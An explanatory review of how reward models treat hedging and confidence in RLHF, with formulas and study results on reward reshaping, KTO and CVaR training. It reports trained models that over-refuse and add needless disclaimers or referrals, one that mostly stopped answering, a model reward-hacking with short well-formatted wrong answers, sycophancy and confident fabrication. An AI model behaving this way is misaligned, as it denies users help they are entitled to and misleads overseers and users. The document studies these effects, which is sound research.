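Later studies changed only the expression of confidence, not the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, with either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models usually scored the high-confidence copy better, whether raters had preferred or rejected the original response. The models chose the rejected response over the preferred one much more often when the rejected response had high confidence and the preferred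 one had low confidence.

On a test of common-sense questions, models from before the reinforcement learning stage spread their stated confidence over the scale, while models trained on preferences gave mostly high numbers. Moon likewise reports that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose after preference optimization.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with words on five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They compared answers beginning "The answer is…" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The table shows how far the five models were from this ranking. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and PlausibleQA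 contains factual questions with believable wrong options.

| Reward model | Points of accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, GSM8K | The same, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |

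Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy, meaning how often the right answer scored above a plain wrong one, by 22.6 points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on GSM8K, well below the 50% expected by chance.

The last two columns matter most for reward asymmetry. A heavy penalty for wrong answers can favour hedging only if hedging reduces that penalty. In nearly all of these tests, hedging lowered the scores of wrong answers too. If a plain answer scores higher whether it is right or wrong, hedging is never the best response, however uncertain the policy is. The raters may well have hated confident errors, but that dislike affects fine-tuning only to the extent that the reward model reproduces it.

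Sensitivity to hedging also depends on how one measures it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) examined the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, using 799 pairs of advice, one harmful and one sound, and counting the hedge words in each response. The difference in the model's scores was barely correlated with the difference in hedge words, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is consistent with the 27-point loss of accuracy in the table, because a "might" inside a paragraph of medical advice is a weaker signal than an opening admission of doubt, and the harmfulness of the advice dominated the scores.

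Puri and Prakash then trained the reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one counted as preferred. The politer responses contained 37% more hedge words. After this training, the correlation on the advice pairs rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Fairly little data can evidently change how a reward model's scores vary with hedging. But the preferred responses were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did. The correlation could have risen because the model learned to reward length or warmth, which go along with hedge words.

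Evidence also suggests that reward models favour vagueness, a different kind of caution. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example of a vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." They compared the scores of four reward models with majority votes from three human judges per question. The reward models scored the vague version higher far more often than people preferred it, and their preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

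The vague sentence about exercise contains no hedge. Its claims are confident, but each is so broad that it could hardly be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. If so, a reward model could learn to prefer vague, safe content from raters who dislike errors, while still giving "I'm not sure" a lower score. The suggestion is untested, and the human judges in the experiment mostly did not share that preference.

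### When fine-tuning increases hedging

InstructGPT's habit and the later bias against doubt are compatible, because the objective has no built-in preference for either style. The formula for the optimal policy gives the condition under which hedging grows. Let $h(y)$ be any feature of a response, such as its number of hedges, or simply 1 if it hedges and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the feature's average becomes

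$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[h\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The denominator is $Z$. Subtracting the reference model's average gives the change that fine-tuning causes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(h,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

When the KL penalty is strong, $r/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and $Z$ is close to 1. As one relaxes the penalty from there, the average at first changes by

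$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(h, r).$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to score higher among the reference model's samples. For a yes-or-no feature such as hedging, it equals $q(1-q)(m_H - m_P)$, where $q$ is the share of the reference model's responses that hedge, and $m_H$ and $m_P$ are the average scores of its hedged and plain responses. So hedging initially grows only on prompts where the hedged samples score better on average. In the earlier example, where 30% of answers were hedged and scored half a point higher, the formula predicts a rise of 10.5 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, to 40.5%, close to the exact figure of 41%.

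Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove these results for any bounded feature and apply them to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They tested the prediction on questions that each included a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. The same procedure would work for hedging, with hedged and plain responses in place of agreeing and correcting ones.

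The approximation fails at the small values of $\beta$ that developers normally use. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would put the share of hedged answers in the same example at 135%. Hedging grows exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, not of $r$, is higher among hedged answers than among plain ones. This average gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose the reference model hedges half the time and every hedged answer scores 0. Of the plain answers, 90% score −0.2 and 10% score 0.5, for an average of −0.13. At $\beta = 1$, hedging rises slightly, to 53%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 6%, because the policy concentrates on the few plain answers that score 0.5.

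That reversal happens only if the high score belongs to particular texts, such as the best-argued ones. If instead every plain answer has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 0.5, depending on facts the model doesn't know, each has an average reward of −0.13, and at $\beta = 0.1$ hedging rises to 79%. Both cases have the same distribution of scores, but in the second the policy can't identify which plain answers will score well, so it hedges instead of giving those.

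Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in scores back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the gap between the average scores of two kinds of response equals the average log-odds that raters choose one kind over the other. One kind can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose raters choose a hedged answer over an ordinary plain answer 60% of the time, but over an excellent one only 1% of the time, and a tenth of the plain answers are excellent. The hedged answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so hedged answers score lower on average. A reward model that couldn't distinguish excellent plain answers from ordinary ones would fit only the overall 54% win rate and score hedged answers higher.

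The covariance also reflects whatever tends to accompany hedging, including length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more. Fein and colleagues found that DeBERTa, the reward model that gave weakeners such low scores in Zhou and colleagues' test, strongly favoured length. On school mathematics, it scored the right answer above a wrong one 49.5% of the time when their lengths were similar, and 83.7% of the time when the right answer was rewritten to be almost three times as long. With such a reward model, a short "I'm not sure, maybe" could lower the score while a page of careful qualifications raised it. The newer reward models mostly had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the right answer was long. If InstructGPT's raters liked fuller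 answers, that preference may have contributed to its long hedged replies, but nobody has separated the effects of length and hedging in that model.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of training on human feedback, because raters penalize admissions of uncertainty. The essay offers no new measurements, but its account fits most reward models that researchers have tested. Under the covariance condition, however, the same training produces more hedging where raters score hedged samples higher.

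### Instructions, topics and what raters know

There is little direct evidence on how rating instructions affect this preference. The main example is still OpenAI's conjecture about InstructGPT, and an experiment that had people rate the same responses with and without a request to reward humility would settle much of the question. There is better evidence that changing the labels can reverse a reward model's preference. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further on data that labeled preferred responses as better when they stated high confidence and rejected responses as better when they stated low confidence. The model had previously scored rejected responses higher when they stated high confidence, but after this training it scored them higher when they stated low confidence. When the team used such a reward model to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, the average gap between stated confidence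 and accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4 points smaller than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the statement of confidence from the response, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and uses the reward

$$\hat r + 2\,(\hat r - c)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $c$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response one point above the average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and a response one point below loses 0.8. This also reduced miscalibration in their tests. But the reward is linear in $s$, so the all-or-nothing result from the previous section applies: the best report is full confidence if the model expects an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise.

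Topic matters too. In Fein and colleagues' tests, four of the five reward models almost always scored hedged answers lower on school mathematics, where each problem has one checkable answer. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time, the only majority for hedging on wrong answers among the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The study did not isolate the cause, and the datasets differ in more than subject matter. All four datasets have questions with definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about political or moral questions. When a request seeks harmful help, raters may favour an evasive reply over a direct one.

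Part of the topic effect may come from how accurate the reward model is on each topic. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the right answer first when no answer contained a hedge. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the plain version of the right answer beat its hedged version less often on questions the reward model got wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, the plain version won 84.6% of the time on questions the model got right and 23.5% on those it got wrong. So the scores contain some information about when doubt is appropriate, though in most cases a general penalty on hedging hides it.

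The researchers removed much of that penalty. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference as a direction, and subtracted each response's component along it before computing the score. The average loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer then fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Plain answers still scored higher on questions where the reward model could identify the right answer, but hedged answers now scored higher in most other cases.

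Human raters face the same difficulty when they don't know the answer, and confident wording makes it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Hosking and colleagues from 2024, in which people found fewer factual errors in more assertive text. The effect can be large enough to reverse what raters teach a model. Take the previous section's example of raters choosing between plain and hedged claims, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong plain claim, and suppose that raters who miss an error treat the claim as true. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that hedges half the time, the optimal policy then depends on how many errors raters catch:

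| Errors that raters catch | Raters choose the plain version | Optimal policy hedges |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 56% |
| Half | 55% | 13% |
| None | 60% | 2% |

The raters' dislike of confident errors is the same in every row. They simply have fewer chances to act on it.

People use hedges when they learn whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which an AI agent answered questions about capital cities. Relying on the agent earned a point if its answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scored nothing. In one version, the agent sounded confident only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, and participants received feedback after every round. At first they relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and nearly 1%. Raters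 who only compare pairs of responses don't get this feedback.

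## Reshaping reward scores so that low ones count more

A developer can pass a reward model's scores through a curve before training on them, so that low scores count for more and high ones for less. The developer then chooses the asymmetry instead of inheriting it from the raters. Researchers have mostly done this to stop models from giving up safety for helpfulness. Two studies also looked at wording, and the reshaped rewards mostly led to fewer disclaimers.

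### How adding scores hides a bad one

Developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then add or average the two scores. A response that scores 5 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each. If the reference model produces these two responses equally often, so does the optimal policy.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two responses by how often raters prefer each one to a benchmark reply. Raters prefer the first 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness. They prefer the second 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% on the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards add up to the same total for both responses, although raters usually prefer the benchmark to the second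 response on one quality.

A rising total reward can also hide a failure during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. In five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. None of the three rewards was faulty. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training with the same equal weights.

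### The Inada transformation

Economists use the Inada conditions to describe how much people gain from having more of something. A starving person gains enormously from a piece of bread, while someone with plenty gains almost nothing. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply a similar curve to reward scores:

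$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2ex] k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score. Above it, gains shrink at a rate that $\gamma$ controls, and at $\gamma = 1$ the curve becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. Below it, each lost point lowers the reshaped score by $k$ points, however low the original score falls, so the penalty for a terrible response is steep but finite.

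With $k = 2$, $\tau = 0$ and the logarithmic curve, scores of 5 and 1 become 1.79 and 0.69, while a score of −2 becomes −4. The next table shows how much more likely the higher-scoring of two responses is under the optimal policy, assuming $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that produces both equally often.

| Scores of the two responses | Odds with raw scores | Odds after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
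| 5 and 1 | 55 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 and −2 | 20 to 1 | 109 to 1 |
| −2 and −4 | 7 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

Reshaping keeps single scores in the same order, so with one reward model it changes only how strongly the policy favors the best response. That change can matter little when the KL penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.2$, the value in the team's experiment, the odds of giving a response that scores 5 over one that scores 1 are about 485 million to 1 before reshaping and 243 to 1 after, so the policy almost always gives the better response either way.

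With two reward models, the transformation can change which response scores highest overall. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a milder one scores 1 for both. The raw totals are 3 and 2. If the developer transforms only the harmlessness score, the totals become 1 and 1.69, so the milder response scores higher.

The same arithmetic applies to disclaimers. Suppose adding one lowers helpfulness by half a point and raises harmlessness by a full point. With raw scores, the disclaimer always raises the total. After the transformation, raising harmlessness from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22 points, so a disclaimer on an already harmless answer lowers the total. On a harmful answer, a disclaimer raises the total more than before, because going from −2 to −1 adds 2 points. Giving low scores extra weight should therefore remove caution from harmless replies and add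 it to risky ones.

The transformation does not, however, discourage a policy from giving answers that could turn out well or badly. A reward model gives each text a single score, and the transformation applies to that score. Suppose half of all raters would score a one-sided answer 5 and the other half −2, while everyone would score a neutral answer 1. If the reward model returns the average, the one-sided answer scores 1.5, which becomes 0.92 after the transformation and still beats the neutral answer's 0.69. Transforming each rater's score before averaging would give the one-sided answer −1.10, which is below the neutral answer's 0.69.

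A program that checks answers gives good and bad outcomes separate scores, so the transformation can change their relative weight. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the transformation changes these scores to 0.69, 0 and −2. The confidence threshold for answering rather than abstaining then rises from 50% to 74%.

### What happened to Gemma's answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, transformed only the harmlessness score, and added it to the helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model then compared answers from the model trained on this reward with answers from a model trained on the raw sum. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the judge rated the new model's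 answer better on about 34% of prompts, worse on 11%, and equal on the remaining 55% or so.

The researchers also switched off each half of the transformation in turn:

| Transformation | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, helpfulness | Ties, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve above the threshold, double slope below | 0.75 | 0.52 | 55% |
| Curve above, ordinary slope below | 0.88 | 0.07 | 82% |
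| No curve above, double slope below | 0.65 | 0.60 | 52% |

In the second row, the model had mostly stopped answering questions, which the team describes as "a very pronounced punting behavior". The disclaimer calculation predicts the opposite, because with an ordinary slope the transformation never gives harmlessness more weight than the raw sum does. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't explain the result.

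These training runs varied a great deal. Three of the 24 settings in the team's search only subtracted or added a constant, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, yet their win rates on the validation prompts ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 on harmlessness and from 0.50 to 0.65 on helpfulness. The winning setting reached 0.77 on harmlessness on the same prompts, not far above this range. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gain comes from the transformation.

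The paper's evidence on wording consists of sample replies. When a user asked for ideas about food and culture, the model trained on raw scores answered with compliments, a smiley and a long notice that it was no substitute for medical advice. It added similar notices to its answers about hot dog toppings and surge protectors. The model trained on transformed scores answered the food and culture question by discussing communities and belonging, with no disclaimer. When asked whether Barbie had a love interest, the raw-score model wrote "I don't think she had a love interest", while the transformed-score model named Ken.

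These examples fit the prediction that harmless replies lose their disclaimers, but the researchers chose them by hand and did not count hedges or disclaimers across the test set. The more direct answers were also sometimes wrong. The model trained on raw scores apologized for not knowing much about the actress Suzanne Somers, while the other model said she played Cindy in *Three's Company*, although her character was Chrissy.

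### A benchmark for each prompt

Raw reward scores have an arbitrary zero point, but its position matters once a curve reshapes the scores. Suppose the responses to two prompts are equally good, but the scores run from 6 to 10 on the first prompt and from −4 to 0 on the second. A curve with its threshold at zero flattens the differences between scores on the first prompt and stretches them on the second.

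Wang and colleagues avoid this by measuring each score against a benchmark for its prompt. They call a response good if raters would prefer it to a benchmark reply, and they aim for a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the probability that the response is good. The optimal policy multiplies it by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the transformed reward. At $\beta = 1$ the two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which under the Bradley-Terry model is

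$$u = \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_0)}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the benchmark's score. Far below the benchmark, $u$ falls by about one point for each point that $r$ falls, and above it $u$ levels off at zero.

Suppose two responses beat the benchmark 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds favor the better one by a factor of 10, although a reader might hardly notice the difference. The transformation reduces the factor to 1.01. Because $u$ has a ceiling, it limits this preference under a weak KL penalty much better than the Inada curve does. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor with $u$ is only 1.09, compared with about 11 billion for raw scores.

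Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both. In the earlier example, the response that beats the benchmark 90% of the time on each quality has an 81% chance of being good on both, while the uneven response has about a 45% chance. The policy now favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

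The team fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and measured how often it told users to consult a professional, a habit that the harmlessness reward encourages. They searched the responses for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Models trained on raw harmlessness scores often gave this advice, but training on transformed scores made it much less common. The benchmark for this test was a canned reply along the lines of "I can't answer that", so a response that already beat a refusal had little to gain from further caution. Counting these words does not distinguish needless referrals from sensible ones, but it covers whole sets of responses, so it is better evidence than the Gemma examples.

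The benchmark was essential, because when the researchers applied the same curve with a fixed zero point for every prompt, performance on helpfulness was worse than with raw scores.

Some reward curves flatten at both ends. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes using the probability of beating the benchmark as the reward, without taking its logarithm. A response two points below the benchmark then gets 0.12 and one five points below gets 0.01, a gap of about 0.11, compared with 2.9 with the logarithm. This curve limits the pursuit of very high scores but gives no extra weight to very low ones.

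### Penalizing uneven scores

Some training setups grade each response on many criteria. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) used 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per prompt and penalized responses that did well on some and badly on others. It compared this method with the one introduced in NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Like GRPO, GDPO standardizes scores within a group of responses to the same prompt, but separately for each criterion, and then averages the results for each response.

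RVPO keeps the standardized scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ but replaces their average with

$$A = -\frac{1}{\rho}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\rho Z_j}\right).$$

When the risk coefficient $\rho$ is close to zero, $A$ is approximately the ordinary average of the response's scores, and when $\rho$ is very large, $A$ is approximately the lowest score. When $\rho$ is small but not negligible, $A$ is roughly the average minus $\rho/2$ times the variance of the scores. This variance measures how much the scores differ across criteria, whereas disagreement between several reward models of the same quality indicates uncertainty about a single score.

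A response with standardized scores of 1.5 and −0.5 has the same average, 0.5, as a response that scores 0.5 on both. With $\rho = 2$, the even response keeps a reward of 0.5, while the uneven one's reward falls to −0.16. The weaker score now accounts for about 98% of that reward's sensitivity to the two scores, so improving that score is almost the only way to raise the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts, using GPT-4o mini to judge the answers against the criteria. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria. The table gives the average scores over five training runs for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

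| How training combined the criteria | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Lowest standardized score only | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |

RVPO clearly beats GDPO, but its best checkpoint is only slightly ahead of training on a single overall grade, by less than the variation between runs. Its main advantage at this size is that its performance declines less by the end of training. With 7 billion parameters, even that advantage over the single grade disappears, with final scores of 0.152 and 0.160.

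Montero and colleagues did not measure hedging. Their closest evidence is a breakdown of HealthBench scores for single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. RVPO scored higher than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and context awareness, and somewhat lower on communication quality and instruction following. Communication quality covers more than tone, so the lower communication score could reflect many kinds of change in the writing.

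RVPO's effect on caution should depend on the criteria. If a response scores lowest on mentioning when to see a doctor, RVPO adds pressure to include that advice, but if it scores lowest on completeness, RVPO adds pressure to give more information. Standardizing also means that a score is low only relative to the other responses in the group. If every response in a group fails a criterion, they all get a standardized score of zero on it, and training does nothing to correct the failure.

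Giving low scores more weight also gives faulty scores more influence. One test on the smallest model replaced the judgments on one criterion with coin flips. Training on the lowest score alone then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times.

### Letting a low safety score take over

A simpler rule switches from one score to another. When Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score was below 0.15 or the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response. In those cases it used only the safety score. According to *Llama 2* (2023), 89% of the responses below the threshold in a test set were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

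A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 therefore gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect on the reward, so a vague safe reply gets the same reward as an informative one with the same safety score. This removes an incentive for informative replies, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 became vaguer. Meta compared successive versions on helpfulness and safety, and those comparisons can't isolate the rule's effect on wording.

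OpenAI later multiplied the safety and helpfulness scores when training GPT-5 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A clearly unsafe reply therefore scores zero, and so does a safe but useless one. A developer can also withhold one reward until another is high enough. In the GDPO study, Liu and colleagues gave an easy reward, such as one for brevity, only when a harder one, such as accuracy, had passed a set level. They found that this protected the harder goal better than giving it a larger weight, because models tended to optimize for the easy reward whatever its weight.

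### Weighting good and bad examples separately

Training can also be asymmetric without any scores. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains directly on responses labeled desirable or undesirable. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In their experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

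The method measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model, $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compares this with a running baseline $z_0$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a desirable example contributes $w_D\,\sigma(b(r-z_0))$ and an undesirable one contributes $w_U\,\sigma(b(z_0-r))$, where $b$ sets how quickly the contributions level off. Training maximizes the average contribution. The developer chooses the weights $w_D$ and $w_U$, which are both 1 by default.

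Raising $w_U$ has an effect much like raising the wrong-answer penalty. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels for some response are "desirable". Since $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, the part of its average contribution that depends on the policy is

$$\big[p\,w_D - (1-p)\,w_U\big]\,\sigma(b(r-z_0)).$$

With the baseline held fixed, training makes the response more likely when the bracket is positive, which means

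$$p > \frac{w_U}{w_D + w_U}.$$

The same confidence threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ applies here, with $w_U/w_D$ in place of $\lambda$. If 70% of raters call a plain answer desirable and 80% say the same of a hedged one, training with equal weights raises the probability of both. Tripling $w_U$ moves the threshold from 50% to 75%, so training raises only the probability of the hedged answer. If raters prefer the plain answer, the same change in weights discourages hedging.

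Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, however many there are of each, and reversing this only for goals such as preventing toxic text. In one of their experiments, halving $w_D$ while leaving $w_U$ at 1 cut accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 30.5%. Their main comparisons measured accuracy, response length and how often a judge preferred the model's answers. A fall in accuracy on such tasks could come from more hedging, worse reasoning or answers in the wrong format, and these measures do not distinguish between those causes.

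## Training on the worst outcomes: conditional value at risk

The reshaping curves in the previous section treat each response separately. A training objective can also depend on a set of rewards and focus on the lowest ones, as conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. Researchers have used CVaR to make hostile or harmful text rarer. In one experiment, it turned the openings of scathing film reviews into lavish praise, a surprising result for a cautious objective.

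### Averaging the lowest rewards

Suppose two models each produce ten equally likely responses, with these rewards:

| Model | Rewards, lowest first | Average | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7, 1, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | −3 | 2.2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. Model A has the higher average, but Model B has the higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, and the two tie at $\alpha = 0.7$.

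To optimize CVaR, it helps to write it as the solution of a small maximization problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here $Z$ is the reward, $\eta$ is a cutoff, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so only outcomes below the cutoff contribute to the average. For model A with $\alpha = 0.2$, cutoffs of 0 and 6 both give −3.5, and a cutoff of 1 gives the maximum, −3, which is the average of −7 and 1.

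Raising the cutoff by a point adds 1 to the expression and subtracts $1/\alpha$ times the share of outcomes below the cutoff. This increases the expression until that share reaches $\alpha$, so the best cutoff is the upper edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Choosing the cutoff is the same problem as estimating the elevator's capacity, with $1/\alpha - 1$ as the penalty for guessing too high. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 9 and the best cutoff is the 10th percentile.

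For a fixed cutoff, all rewards above it count the same, and each point by which a reward falls below it counts $1/\alpha$ times. The Inada curve has a similar bend, but the developer chooses where that bend goes. CVaR's cutoff rises as the model improves, so a reward that was once well above it can later fall among the worst.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to models that continue a text someone else has started. In their main task, GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, receives the opening of a film review and writes up to 48 more tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward is a sentiment score from a classifier trained on film reviews, so the best continuation is the one that the classifier finds most positive. Each training iteration has four steps:

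1. Draw 128 openings and have the model write one continuation for each.
2. Score the results with the classifier.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring ones and discard the rest.
4. Update the model with PPO on those it kept, with the usual KL penalty.

The number of samples kept in step 3 falls during training. For the first 30 iterations the algorithm keeps all 128, so this stage is ordinary fine-tuning. It then drops roughly one more sample every two iterations until it reaches the target of $\alpha = 0.4$, or 52 samples, at iteration 185. The run ends at iteration 194, so the model trains at full risk aversion for only the last ten iterations.

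Early in training, the worst continuations are nearly all failures. The slow start gives the model some successes to learn from, which it would mostly lack if it trained only on those continuations. The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive reviews for the same reason.

The standard gradient for CVaR would make all of the worst samples less likely, because it multiplies each sample's contribution by its reward minus the cutoff, which is never positive. PPO instead compares each sample's reward with a learned prediction, so a continuation that scores badly overall can become more likely if it scores better than predicted for such a hostile opening.

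The model writes only one continuation per opening, so the worst 40% of a batch is selected across openings. Many of those samples score badly because the opening was scathing, whatever the model wrote next. The method therefore shifts training toward hard prompts, which is different from protecting against an unlucky response to an ordinary prompt.

### Results on hostile prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the models on the hardest prompts, which for film reviews were openings that scored −2.5 or lower. They also trained models to continue toxic text politely, using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and passages from the web (RealToxicityPrompts). In those two tasks, a higher score means less toxic text.

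| Task | Model | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages of three training runs. On film reviews, the standard deviations between runs were 0.37 and 0.51, so the difference of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error. The differences on the toxicity tasks are smaller, but they far exceed the variation between runs. GPT-J had a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

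With risk-averse training, the average reward over all prompts rose too, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on film reviews, whereas the risk-averse choice in the ten-outcome example had a lower average. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ for GPT-2 from 0.4 to 0.2, its average film score rose from 1.57 to 1.76. If ordinary training had reached the optimum of its own objective, any model with a higher average reward would have to be further from the reference model than the ordinarily trained one. So either the risk-averse models moved further, or the ordinary runs stopped short of their optimum.

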